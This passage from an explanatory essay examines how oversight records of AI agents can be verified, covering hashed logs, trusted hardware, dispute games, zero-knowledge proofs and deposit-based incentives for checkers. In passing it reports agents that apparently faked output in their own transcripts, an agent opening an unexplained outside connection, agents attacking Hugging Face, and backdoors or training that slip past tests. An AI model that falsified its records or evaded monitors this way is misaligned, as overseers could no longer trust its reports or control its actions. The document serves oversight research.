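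Nobody in this system holds a token or posts a deposit. The watchers check the logs to protect their own domain names or for their own research. The penalty for an authority is that browsers reject its certificates, which leaves it with little to sell. Power is concentrated even though anyone can take part. In the Symantec case, Google was the injured party, investigated the problem, ran logs and made the browser that imposed the penalty.

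The logs themselves have needed monitoring. In 2016 Izenpe, a Spanish authority that ran a log, lost that role after it reused its signing key for testing and accidentally produced a split view. Chrome users can now opt in to having some of the certificates they encounter checked against the logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) gives the chance of catching a dishonest log as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that Chrome checks any one certificate and *n* is the number of false certificates sent to participating users. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of being caught, but one who sends ten has only about a 10% chance. The checks therefore deter mass surveillance much better than they deter attacks on a few chosen people. Outsiders can't repeat the checks, because Google does them internally.

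Public entries can also go unread. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of an internet service that Cloudflare runs. All twelve appeared in public logs. Cloudflare operates certificate logs and a service that warns customers about such certificates, yet it learned of these twelve from outsiders in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that its alerts didn't cover numerical addresses and were so noisy that the company hadn't turned them on everywhere. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It called the discovery lucky because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, since most software that connects to this service doesn't require logging.

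### Unaltered, complete, true and understood

Hashing is a good way to detect whether a record has been altered, but an unaltered record may still be incomplete, untrue or understood by no one. If the laboratory with the unexplained connection had sent out a root every minute, an engineer who wanted to delete the agent's entry unnoticed would have had less than a minute to do it. That would nearly rule out deletion as an explanation but leave the other explanations open.

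Completeness depends on how entries get into the log. Agent logs usually come from the harness, the program that passes messages between an AI model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness and then made the harness write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

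Records can also have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that it had rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the saved records showed no sign that anything was missing.

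Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing an agent's log can't reveal what the agent left out of it. An agent that sends and logs three approved emails produces the same log whether or not it also sends an unapproved fourth email without logging it, so nobody who reads only that log can tell which happened. The remedy is a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the log of a gateway that every email has to pass through. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain products, but as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

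Dai and colleagues tested such a second record. Their test environment kept its own account of what passed between harness and model, which they compared with the harness's log in both directions. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On a different set of altered records, where readers saw only the harness's log, one of the better AI readers noticed 49% of the changes and a human panel noticed 37%. The tasks were small programming jobs and the researchers controlled the second record, so catching a company determined to mislead them would be harder.

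The gateway is independent of the agents but not of the laboratory, whose staff could edit both records. A better device would hash each connection as it happens and send the hash straight to outside witnesses. Like the browsers, it could also refuse to open a connection until a witness has returned a receipt. An agent that found a way around the device would still leave no trace in either record, though the owner of the outside server might have a record of the connection.

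Hashes can help more directly when a company has the records but withholds some. A company that publishes a Merkle tree's root also publishes the number of entries. If OpenAI had kept such a tree for its transcripts, Wijk and colleagues would have known how many existed when they received the first 285, and could have asked about the rest.

A hash cannot show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. Some of OpenAI's agents appear to have faked output in their own transcripts, and a hash of the finished transcript would not have revealed this. In the laboratory, the gateway might assign connections to the wrong agent because someone entered the wrong network address. Comparing two records can expose a false entry if both should contain the event, but not if only one could have captured it or if both rely on the same mistaken address list.

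Even if the entry for the connection were complete and accurate, someone would still have to work out what the agent was trying to do. Similarly, in Zhao's example, a signed approval shows that a user's account authorised an email but not what the user understood when they clicked.

### Why recording a model does not make it trustworthy

Allen and colleagues list as a misconception some blockchain advocates' expectation that putting a model's training data and outputs on a blockchain will make the model itself trustworthy. An entry that lists the training data is the developer's claim, which the blockchain preserves but does not test. Even if the list is exact, the training procedure and computing environment also shape how the model behaves. Because most training involves randomness, Allen and colleagues think it infeasible to confirm a model by repeating the training and comparing results.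 There is also no generally reliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training, by inspecting the finished model.

Recorded outputs have a similar weakness. An entry recording that model X gave answer Z to question Y doesn't prove that X produced the answer. Proving that takes special hardware or computationally intensive cryptography, and the proof still wouldn't show whether X gives good answers. Allen and colleagues write that blockchains make "transactions transparent, not reasoning". They do see a use for publishing the hash of a publicly downloadable model, so that users can check that they have the genuine file.

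The survey received industry funding, and one of its two editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which develops blockchain oracles. The survey's scepticism on this point goes against those interests, which makes it more persuasive. The same interests are a reason for some caution about the alternatives it favours, which include trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs.

### Publishing hashes instead of logs

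Certificates are public documents, so anyone can search certificate logs for their own name. But an AI company's logs contain customers' data, trade secrets and sometimes working instructions for an attack, and ordinary blockchains don't keep their contents confidential. The usual solution, which *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* adopts, is to keep sensitive records off-chain and publish only their hashes.

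A hash can still reveal a short or predictable entry. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until it discloses the entry.

Merkle trees also allow partial disclosure. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish thirty passages of agents' reasoning. If OpenAI had hashed each passage separately, built a tree from the hashes and published its root in July, it could have attached a short proof to each of the thirty. Readers could then have confirmed that the wording had not changed since July, without seeing the other passages. They would still have had to rely on the investigators to say whether the thirty were typical.

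Hiding the contents also removes the public watchers who made Certificate Transparency work. Outsiders can confirm that a company publishes a root every night, but only people the company gives access can look for misconduct in the entries. Those people also need the original files. If the company loses them or refuses to hand them over, they can't be recovered from the hash, so a regulator relying on hashes would need someone else to hold an encrypted copy of the logs.

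## Proving that a computation was run as claimed

A laboratory could have an outside assessor approve one model, then run another while still recording the approved one in its log. Customers who pay for access to a model have a similar worry. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways the seller could save money without telling them, such as running a smaller model, rounding the model's numbers more coarsely or skipping some of its layers.

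The four main methods for checking such claims usually start with the developer publishing a hash of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The developer later claims that the model with those weights produced a certain output from a certain input, and supplies evidence. Running the model in a smart contract would be too expensive, and even projects that market themselves as decentralised AI generally avoid it. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compares ten of them and lists only one, Cortex, that runs AI models on the blockchain itself.

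### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a chip that can certify which program it ran. The operator loads the program, the model and the input into it. The rest of the machine, including its administrator, is not supposed to be able to read or alter anything inside. The chip signs the result with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature. Allen and colleagues describe a design in which a smart contract checks the signature and then acts on the result.

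This is the most practical of the four methods today. The chip runs the model once, the check takes one signature, and nobody has to wait for objections. Allen and colleagues call it highly efficient, but Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), who propose a competing method in *TAO*, object that the protected area's limited storage and computing capacity slow the work down. A TEE can also hide the weights and the input, and in principle it can be used for training too. In an example from Allen and colleagues, several hospitals pool patient records inside a TEE and get back a model with a certificate showing who contributed data and how the model was trained. However, Song notes that the method works only on certain graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

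The certificate is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's keys and built-in software. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks that defeat such hardware's protections. Anyone who obtained a signing key could certify a computation that never took place, and so could the manufacturer, whether by choice or because a government compelled it. Many attacks are also easier for a site operator with physical access to the chip, and in AI oversight the operator is normally the company under inspection. Allen and colleagues therefore consider TEEs suitable only where there is already some basis for trusting the operator. An inspector could seal the server room, but the certificate's reliability would then depend on the inspector.

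### Halving the disputed stretch

A dispute game treats a result as correct unless somebody objects. One party puts down a deposit, runs the computation and posts the result. Others can then re-run the computation and dispute the result during a fixed period called the challenge window. The result becomes final if nobody disputes it in that time. If somebody does, the contract has to determine who is right without running the whole computation itself.

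A contract can settle a dispute about a computation by executing a single step, because two parties who start from the same state and finish in different ones must diverge at a particular step. Each party hashes the contents of the computer's memory after every step. Suppose they disagree about a run of 16 steps. The parties give the contract their hashes after step 8, which match, so they diverge in the second half. The hashes after step 12 differ, those after step 10 match, and those after step 11 differ. The parties therefore agree up to step 10 and disagree about step 11. The contract executes step 11 and takes the deposit of whoever got it wrong.

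Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so four rounds were enough to narrow 16 steps to one, and forty are enough for 2^40 steps, or about 1.1 trillion. The contract's work therefore hardly grows with the size of the computation. Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism already use dispute games to move large numbers of simple computations off-chain.

All this assumes that at least one honest party is checking. That party needs the model and the input, enough computing power to re-run the work, and a way to get an objection onto the blockchain before the window closes. It also needs a reason to check, which the next section discusses. If nobody meets these conditions, a false result becomes final. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that if every party lies, *Verde*, their dispute system for AI, exposes all but one of the liars and accepts the last one's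 answer.

Access to the model is probably the hardest condition for leading AI companies to satisfy, since a challenger cannot re-run a model from a hash of its weights. Yao and colleagues designed their system for models with public weights, but they suggest that closed models could also benefit if companies disclosed commitments, such as hashes of the weights, to "permissioned parties". Those parties would also need the weights to re-run the work, so the challengers would in practice be people the company gives access to, much like embedded evaluators.

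Dispute games are also slow. An unchallenged result isn't final until the challenge window closes, and a challenged one takes longer. If each round allows an hour for replies, 40 rounds can take 40 hours. That delay may be acceptable for settling a payment, but it is far too long for stopping an agent that has left its test network.

### Why AI computations are harder to check

The dispute game needs two honest parties to get exactly the same answer, and with AI models they often don't. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. With three digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each sum rounds back down, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. GPUs split long sums among many parallel workers, and the order of addition varies between chips and sometimes between two runs on the same chip. If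 the results differ, the contract would treat an honest party as dishonest. The discrepancy can also grow, because if rounding changes one token, every later token may change.

Hashing memory after each step also takes a lot of computation. Existing dispute games keep the memory in a Merkle tree. For a memory of 2^30 cells, the tree has 30 levels, so changing one cell means recomputing about 30 hashes. Allen and colleagues think this is probably why systems built for ordinary programs haven't carried over to AI.

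Training is harder to verify than inference, which means running a finished model. It needs orders of magnitude more computation and storage, and it takes in far more data. Arun and colleagues found that hashing the full training state of a model with 8 billion weights took around 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. A training run has many thousands of steps, so hashing after every one would add a lot of time.

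### Identical results or bounded deviations

Verde and TAO both shorten the search by comparing operators (large operations such as matrix multiplication) instead of single processor instructions. They handle rounding in opposite ways.

Verde uses a software library, RepOps, that performs additions in the same order on every chip so that honest parties get identical results. If two parties disagree about a training run, both submit hashes from, for example, 20 points along the way. The referee finds the first point at which the hashes differ, and both parties re-run only the stretch before it, saving hashes at closer intervals. They repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to one training step. The re-running adds up to less than 6% of the original run. The parties then compare the operators within that step, and the referee recomputes the first one in dispute. Arun and colleagues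 estimate that this recomputation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The fixed order slows every computation, whether or not anyone disputes the result. On one type of data-centre GPU, a Llama model with about 1 billion weights took 58% longer for inference and 67% longer for training. An 8-billion-weight Llama, on a version of that GPU with more memory, took 98% longer for inference and 126% longer for a light form of further training. At least two parties also have to run the whole job, which at least doubles the total computation. RepOps works on one GPU at a time and uses 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually spread large models over many GPUs and often use lower precision. Allen and colleagues add that Verde's referee must be able to multiply large matrices, so a smart contract can't easily be used as the referee.

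TAO allows results to differ between chips, within limits. Before deployment, the people running it measure how much the results of each operation in the model vary across several types of GPU, and they publish those ranges along with the model's hash. Yao and colleagues found that TAO slowed Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with about 8 billion weights, by 0.3%. A challenger objects only if its own result differs from the posted one by more than the published range allows. In tests on four models, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the model once. Each dispute used about 2 million gas, the unit in which the Ethereum blockchain charges for computation, compared with roughly 226,000 for posting an unchallenged result.

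Tolerance leaves an attacker some room. Yao and colleagues tried to change the models' answers by nudging intermediate values within the permitted range. When that range was set by the theoretical worst-case limits for floating-point arithmetic, up to 2.4% of their attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded against the measured ranges, which are 100 to 1,000 times narrower for language models. This is encouraging, though a better attack may be found.

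A program can check the worst-case limits, but to apply the narrower, measured ranges TAO uses a committee, whose members each re-run the disputed operator and vote. The verdict is reliable only if most of them are honest. TAO therefore avoids Verde's slowdown by reintroducing a panel that people have to trust, though the panel decides a very narrow question. Two of TAO's designers, Jianzhu Yao and Pramod Viswanath, are among the many co-authors of the survey by Allen and colleagues, which describes TAO at more length than competing systems.

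### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need for a challenger. The party that ran the model produces a proof that the computation was run correctly, and anyone can check it without the weights. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that this claim is true, so the developer can keep the weights secret.

The prover turns the computation into equations between polynomials, which encode the weights, the input and every intermediate result, and publishes a commitment to the polynomials, similar to a hash. The prover must then show that the equations hold at a random point. This point comes from hashing the commitment, so no checker has to be present. The method works because two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a billion and there are 2^124 points to choose from, someone who altered a single number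 would escape detection with a probability below 1 in 10^28.

This works even if nobody is honest, provided the cryptography and the checking program are sound. The obstacle has been the amount of computing needed to produce a proof, which is falling quickly. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues wrote that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg 2026) reported a factor of 41 to 50 for Qwen2.5-32B, or about 90 against a faster standard way of running the model. A proof covering 4,096 tokens cost about 6.4 cents in GPU time. Solberg compares Sable with zkLLM, a system from 2024, and FlashProve, which Anthropic built. Each time below is for a single GPU, but the GPU types differ.

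| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion in use for each token | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens, one output token each | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
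| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion weights | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 seconds | No |

The systems prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would give away a secret model. The proofs are also large, at 106 to 477 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte) across the three models tested, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. That may suit an auditor, but it is far too much for a smart contract. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but by default each proof covers only one token. Even when a proof covers a whole reply, a reply that the company has cut short passes as complete.

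Text length also limits these proofs. Solberg ran out of GPU memory when trying to produce a proof for a text of about 32,000 tokens, whereas many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were several million tokens long.

Rounding is a problem here too. Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so every result is exact. On one standard set of texts, Sable's version picked the same most likely next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. A company would have to serve this altered version to its customers, or its proof would be about a model it doesn't serve.

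Song tries to avoid the problem by leaving the normal model running and proving only a random sample of its operations, each within a tolerance for rounding. Under the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch companies that save money on a large scale, such as by switching to a cheaper model. They would be a poor fit for overseeing agents, where a single altered command may matter. Lowering the tolerated share of replaced tokens from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of 6.6.

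### Proofs about training

Proving a whole training run is not yet feasible for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network much smaller than today's language models. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

Liang and colleagues tackle the easier problem of proving how well a finished model does on a test. The auditor first chooses how to score the model and what score would be acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test material, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the questions. Finally, the developer proves the score. On texts of 512 tokens, the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These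 figures are sums of separate timings for the main operations, not times for a complete proof.

An outside assessor might find this more useful than a proof of the training run, because it would let them test a model they aren't allowed to see, for example by scoring how readily it refuses dangerous requests. Like any test, though, the method would miss a backdoor that responds to a secret phrase unless the auditor happened to include the phrase. A developer could also train a model to do well on tests of shutdown resistance in general, as in John Steidley's example, without knowing the questions.

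### Statistical proofs

Statistical proofs of inference require much less computation than full cryptographic proofs but give a weaker guarantee. They rely on the observation that if two neural networks give noticeably different answers, the numbers they compute internally will also differ. The developer commits to the weights in advance and, for each answer, to all of these internal numbers. The checker picks one number in the output at random and follows a path back through the network to the input. At each layer, the developer must disclose the relevant weights and internal numbers, and the checker tests whether they are consistent.

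*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares this method with zkLLM on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Committing to the internal numbers took 5.8 milliseconds, while producing zkLLM's proof took 388.3 seconds. The statistical proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, but checking it took 12 milliseconds. The checker gets a verdict without waiting for a challenge window.

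The saving depends on an assumption about how the developer would cheat. Allen and colleagues explain that the guarantee is strong if the developer runs a different real model, such as a cheaper one or a version without its safety training. Protecting against a developer who invents the internal numbers is still an open research problem. Each proof also discloses a few of the weights. The method is therefore better suited to routine checks on a company that might cut corners than to investigating one that is determined to deceive.

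### What a perfect proof would show

If these problems were solved and every output came with an instant, free and unforgeable proof, the proof would show that a model with specific weights produced that output from a specific input. This would be useful, because nobody could have produced a valid proof for the false sentence that Dai and colleagues made a harness insert into its log.

The proof would not show that the model's input was true. Song expressly excludes the accuracy of what outside tools report to the model, so an agent could act on false information and still produce output with a valid proof. The laboratory could also run a second copy of the model and never request proofs of what it did. An inspector would need some other record to find that copy, such as the gateway's records or a count of the chips in use.

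A proof also would not show that an output was safe or permitted. In the Monday case, it could confirm that the agent's model wrote the command that opened the connection, which would rule out the engineer's software updater. Someone would still have to decide whether the agent's instructions allowed the command. In the attack on Hugging Face, all the agents' commands would have had valid proofs, because OpenAI's models did write them. Wijk and colleagues could have used the proofs to identify which models took part, but not to determine whether the test's flawed design had contributed to the attack.

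## Paying checkers to be honest with deposits and penalties

A dispute game works only if somebody bothers to re-run the computation, and an approval means little if the laboratory can buy it. Designers of cryptoeconomic mechanisms try to solve both problems with deposits that checkers can lose (stakes and slashing) and rewards for catching other people's errors. The conditions for this to work are easy to write down, but the numbers in them are hard to estimate for AI.

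### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose the laboratory offers an outside checker a bribe, *B*, to certify that Monday's unexplained connection was harmless. The checker has posted a stake, *S*. With probability *p*, someone later proves the certificate false and the contract confiscates the stake. If the checker keeps the bribe either way, the average gain from taking it is

*B* − *pS*

A checker who cares only about money will take the bribe whenever this is positive, so the stake must be at least *B*/*p* to keep the checker honest. For a bribe of $10 million and a 10% chance of detection, the stake must be at least $100 million. If a court could also recover the bribe, this would fall only to $90 million. Using better records to raise the chance of detection to 50% would cut it from $100 million to $20 million.

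Threshold approval lets smaller parties share the burden. If five of seven checkers must sign and each has $20 million at stake, each will want at least $2 million to lie, so the laboratory again needs at least $10 million to bribe five of them. But all seven must post deposits, which ties up $140 million.

Honest checkers bear costs too. If their money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a $100 million stake costs them $5 million a year. Wrongful penalties could cost more. If an honest verdict has a 1% chance of being ruled false and the checker then loses the whole stake, the average loss is $1 million per verdict, and the checker would need a higher fee than that to take the work. Blockchains can reduce this problem by confiscating stakes for offences that leave proof, such as signing two conflicting blocks, but misjudging what an agent was trying to do leaves no such proof.

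### Why checking stops paying

A checker who can't be bribed may still skip the checking. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015), in *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer*, described this problem among cryptocurrency miners, who earn money by adding blocks to a blockchain but are expected to check each other's blocks for free. Time spent checking slows a miner in the race to add the next block. Luu and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners have good reason to accept unvalidated blocks.

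In July 2015, the Bitcoin network split into conflicting versions. According to an official alert cited in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* (Wilcox, 2015), many miners had stopped fully verifying blocks before building on them, which allowed the split to persist.

The condition for checking to pay is simple. If a check costs *c*, catching a fault pays *R*, and a fraction *q* of the items contain faults, then checking pays only when

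*qR* > *c*

If checking an item costs $1,000 and finding a fault earns $100,000, checkers lose money on average once fewer than 1% of items contain faults. If four checkers find the same fault and split the reward, the threshold rises to 4%. So when deterrence works, checkers no longer have a reason to check, and once they stop, cheating becomes safe again.

Raising the reward helps only up to a point. If a check costs $1,000 and one item in 100,000 contains a fault, the reward has to exceed $100 million, and someone has to fund it. A flat fee for each check doesn't help, because a checker can collect it without looking. Rewards also need a penalty for false alarms, or people could challenge everything and collect whenever they happened to be right. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed combining rewards with such penalties for Bitcoin.

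### Truebit's planted errors

If real faults are too rare to keep checkers interested, the system can insert deliberate ones. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, used this idea in Truebit, a design for moving heavy computations off Ethereum. They credit the idea to Buterin and Vlad Zamfir, another Ethereum developer.

The solver, who performs the computation, prepares a correct answer and a wrong one and publishes the hash of each. The hash of the next block on the blockchain, combined with a secret random number that the solver committed to earlier, determines which answer the solver must put forward. About once in 1,000 tasks, it is the wrong one. Checkers have to decide whether to object before the solver reveals the secret number, so they can't tell in advance which tasks contain a planted error. Anyone who catches one wins a jackpot,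 and the solver then reveals the correct answer.

Planted errors keep *q* at 0.1% or above even if nobody cheats. A check that costs $1,000 is then profitable on average if the jackpot exceeds $1 million. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. A customer with a $1,000 task would pay another $5,000 to $50,000, whereas having a second party repeat the work would cost about $1,000. The cheaper option works only if the customer can trust the second party, and Teutsch and Reitwießner refuse to assume that a public network contains even one reliably honest and diligent participant.

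Large prizes also attract people who want to manipulate them. Truebit at least halves the total jackpot with each additional challenge, so that nobody gains by challenging under several names. But an attacker who finds a planted error could challenge it a hundred times and shrink the prize to almost nothing. Honest checkers might then leave, and the attacker could submit a false answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner reply that checkers should pick tasks at random. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that at least one looks at any given task is above 99%. Solvers could also publish their secret numbers early, which would tell checkers which tasks had no jackpot. Under Truebit's rules, a solver who does this loses the deposit, and half of it goes to whoever reported the leak.

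*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) argued that people might still be tempted to skip checks in the original design. It replaced the planted errors and jackpots with a requirement that several solvers chosen for a task each submit an answer. If their answers differed, a dispute game followed. Solvers who colluded could still agree on a false answer, which would stand unless an outsider challenged it.

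Convincing fakes are hard to make when checkers oversee AI agents. A planted error in a computation can be any wrong number, but a planted breach in an agent's log has to look real, and checkers may learn to spot the fakes. Still, an oversight team could plant fakes to test its checkers without using tokens. Wijk and colleagues were unsure how much their AI readers had missed in the Hugging Face transcripts. They could have added some doctored transcripts and counted how many the readers caught, much as Dai and colleagues tested readers on altered logs.

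### Budish's argument about cost

In *Trust at Scale*, the economist Budish (2024) asks what it costs to secure a blockchain that anyone can join anonymously. His argument, first circulated in 2018, has three steps.

1. Validators keep joining as long as there is a profit to make, so in the end they spend about as much on each block as the system pays them. Call that payment *F*.
2. An attacker who controls a majority can rewrite the record. This means outspending the honest validators for as long as the attack lasts, at a cost of *T* × *F*, where *T* combines the attack's size and duration.
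3. If the attack would earn *V*, deterring it requires *T* × *F* > *V*, so the payment for every block has to exceed *V*/*T*.

In Budish's main example for Bitcoin, *T* is about 20, so deterring an attack worth $1 billion would take payments of about $50 million per block. The average payment in recent years has been about $250,000. Bitcoin adds a block roughly every ten minutes, so the annual bill would be $2.6 trillion. For an attack worth $40 billion, the annual bill would equal the whole world's GDP. The attacker also collects the payments for blocks added during the attack, so the attack costs nothing under ideal conditions, which Budish calls unrealistic.

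Budish compares this to a bank that relies entirely on guards and must always have enough of them to defeat any robbers. An ordinary bank needs only a few guards because robbers also risk police reinforcements and prison. The same police and courts protect thousands of banks, so the cost of protection doesn't rise in proportion to the money protected.

The main reply is that an attacker may lose capital as well as running costs. Bitcoin's specialised chips are useless for most other work, so an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would make the attacker's chips worthless. Budish accepts this and calculates that it would make security about 2,500 times cheaper, which may explain why nobody has yet brought down Bitcoin or Ethereum this way. But this protection depends on a crash that would ruin honest holders too, and it doesn't deter a saboteur who has bet on the price falling.

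Ethereum, which switched from mining to stakes in 2022, tries to punish only the guilty. Validators holding two-thirds of the stake must sign each block, so if two conflicting blocks are approved, at least a third of the stake must have signed both. The protocol can identify and destroy that stake. Budish counts this as a real improvement, but an attacker with two-thirds or more can withdraw its stake before the penalty takes effect. Validators with over a third can also stop the system by staying silent, which looks the same as a network fault. Ethereum penalises silence slowly, and Budish calculates that an attacker could halt it for a day at a cost of 0.09% of the honest stake.

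Security also costs less if recipients wait longer before treating a payment as final. Assuming an attacker could steal an hour's worth of payments, Budish estimates that security costs 30% of the money changing hands if recipients wait an hour, and 3.3% if they wait a day. Others have pointed out that banks and card networks are expensive too, partly because they face little competition, and Budish agrees that this is the right comparison.

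Budish's argument applies less to most of the oversight schemes in earlier sections, because he exempts shared records whose keepers are known and trusted. If seven named organisations sign a laboratory's log each night, each has a reputation to lose and a court can summon it. This system can work without deposits, but it relies on the conventional institutions that some advocates of decentralisation hope to avoid.

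### Applying the conditions to an AI laboratory

Allen and colleagues found that decentralised governance has not yet been meaningfully adopted in mainstream AI, so there is little practical experience to draw on. The bribery condition can still show where deposits would be less likely to keep checkers honest.

The value of a false approval may be far more than $10 million. If a new model would earn a laboratory $1 billion a month and a truthful report would delay its release by three months, the laboratory could afford a bribe of up to $3 billion. At a 10% chance of detection, the checkers would need to have $30 billion at stake to deter a bribe that large. Even that deposit might cover only a small part of the harm if a dangerous system got out. Teutsch and Reitwießner admit that no penalty scheme can deter every attack on Truebit, because Truebit has no way to measure what a false answer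 is worth to someone outside it.

Some people would lie for reasons other than money. A foreign government might want a rival's system to fail, and an employee might believe the tests were a waste of time. AI agents are harder to deter with deposits. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* proposes that agents post stakes, but it evaluates the idea only through a qualitative case study of property sales. In the Hugging Face case, confiscating a deposit would have cost whoever posted it, probably OpenAI, and might have made the company more careful. But there is no reason to think it would have deterred agents that were trying to understand a scoring program.

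Evidence may also come too late. A hidden backdoor might surface three years after a checker approved the model. If the contract returns deposits after three weeks, the checker has no deposit left to lose by then, so *p* is effectively zero. Locking up $100 million for three years would solve this, but at 5% a year it would cost the checker about $15 million in lost income.

A stake held in a cryptocurrency can lose value when it is most needed. If the token falls by 60%, a $100 million stake becomes $40 million and, at a 10% chance of detection, deters bribes of only up to $4 million. News that the checkers had approved a dangerous model could itself cause such a fall. Truebit has a related problem. Its contract has no direct access to exchange rates, so it can't check whether a reward still covers the cost of the work. Truebit's designers planned to update the figure by hand at first.

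Large deposits also favour the rich over the competent. METR probably couldn't put up $100 million, but a laboratory's investors could. A smaller deposit would let more qualified people take part, but it would also make each of them cheaper to bribe.

### GaleStorm

*GaleStorm™*, a 2026 proposal by Young, Teske and Thornton, combines most of these ideas in a system for auditing AI decisions. They apply it to medical billing and digital assets but argue that it would suit any AI system whose mistakes have serious consequences. In the billing version, an insurer's software judges claims automatically, and six independent AI agents audit its decisions.

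The operator of the six agents posts a bond and runs them, along with a fixed set of rules, in a trusted execution environment. In one example, four of the six object to a $14,200 claim for knee surgery, and the system refers the claim for review, then issues a signed receipt with the verdict. Other parties with stakes vote on whether the receipt is valid, and their vote opens a challenge window of 15 to 60 minutes. The surgeon can post a deposit to dispute the verdict. To see private evidence, the surgeon must persuade an "impartial arbiter" and post more money for more sensitive material. A successful challenger receives part of the operator's bond.

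In a worked example, an operator with a bond of 5,000 credits loses a quarter of it, or 1,250 credits, for a proven fault, before any adjustment for severity. The challenger gets half of that penalty. If only one false verdict in ten were discovered, the average penalty per false verdict would be 125 credits, so a slightly larger bribe would be worth taking. GaleStorm would scale bonds to the value of the claims, but its designers have not tested what scale would be enough.

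Young and colleagues ran into the verifier's dilemma. In their simulations, challengers reduced fraud, lost their income and left, and then fraud came back. They propose an "anchor challenger", a party such as an insurer that loses money from fraud and keeps checking even when bounties are scarce. Subscriptions would help pay for the work. This is sensible, but it amounts to appointing a permanent inspector with an interest in the result. An insurer has good reason to look for false claims but much less reason to look for valid claims that its own software rejected. Young and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor concentrates power among those who benefit most.

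Their published tests mostly measure speed and consistency. The program that applies the fixed rules gave identical results in 10,000 runs on Intel and AMD processors. Checking a receipt took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. One data-centre machine produced about 38,000 receipts a second, compared with the around 450 claims a second that American healthcare generates. Six agents working in parallel took about a third of a second.

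None of these tests measured how often the agents catch a wrong decision. The design calls for agents with different architectures so that they don't all make the same mistakes, but in the tests every agent used the same small language model. Young and colleagues still plan to test the system against deliberate attacks, audit its privacy, look for leaks from the trusted hardware and simulate the challengers' market under game-theoretic conditions. Their economic figures come from simulation rather than a working market, so their claim that honesty becomes everyone's best strategy is a prediction. They disclose that companies connected to the project, one of which Young founded, have applied for patents on parts of it.

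### What human reviewers stand to lose

Human reviewers rarely post deposits, but they have other things to lose. The bribery condition covers these too if *S* stands for everything a reviewer would lose if caught.

| At risk | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A contract can take it immediately once someone has established misconduct | Limited to the amount posted, and ties up capital |
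| Salary | The reviewer needs no capital and can't withdraw future pay in advance | Small beside a large bribe, and rewards attendance more than care |
| Reputation | Builds up over years and affects all future work | Depends on whose good opinion the reviewer needs |
| Licence | Its loss can end a career, and a panel can make allowance for honest mistakes | Needs a licensing body that the industry doesn't control |
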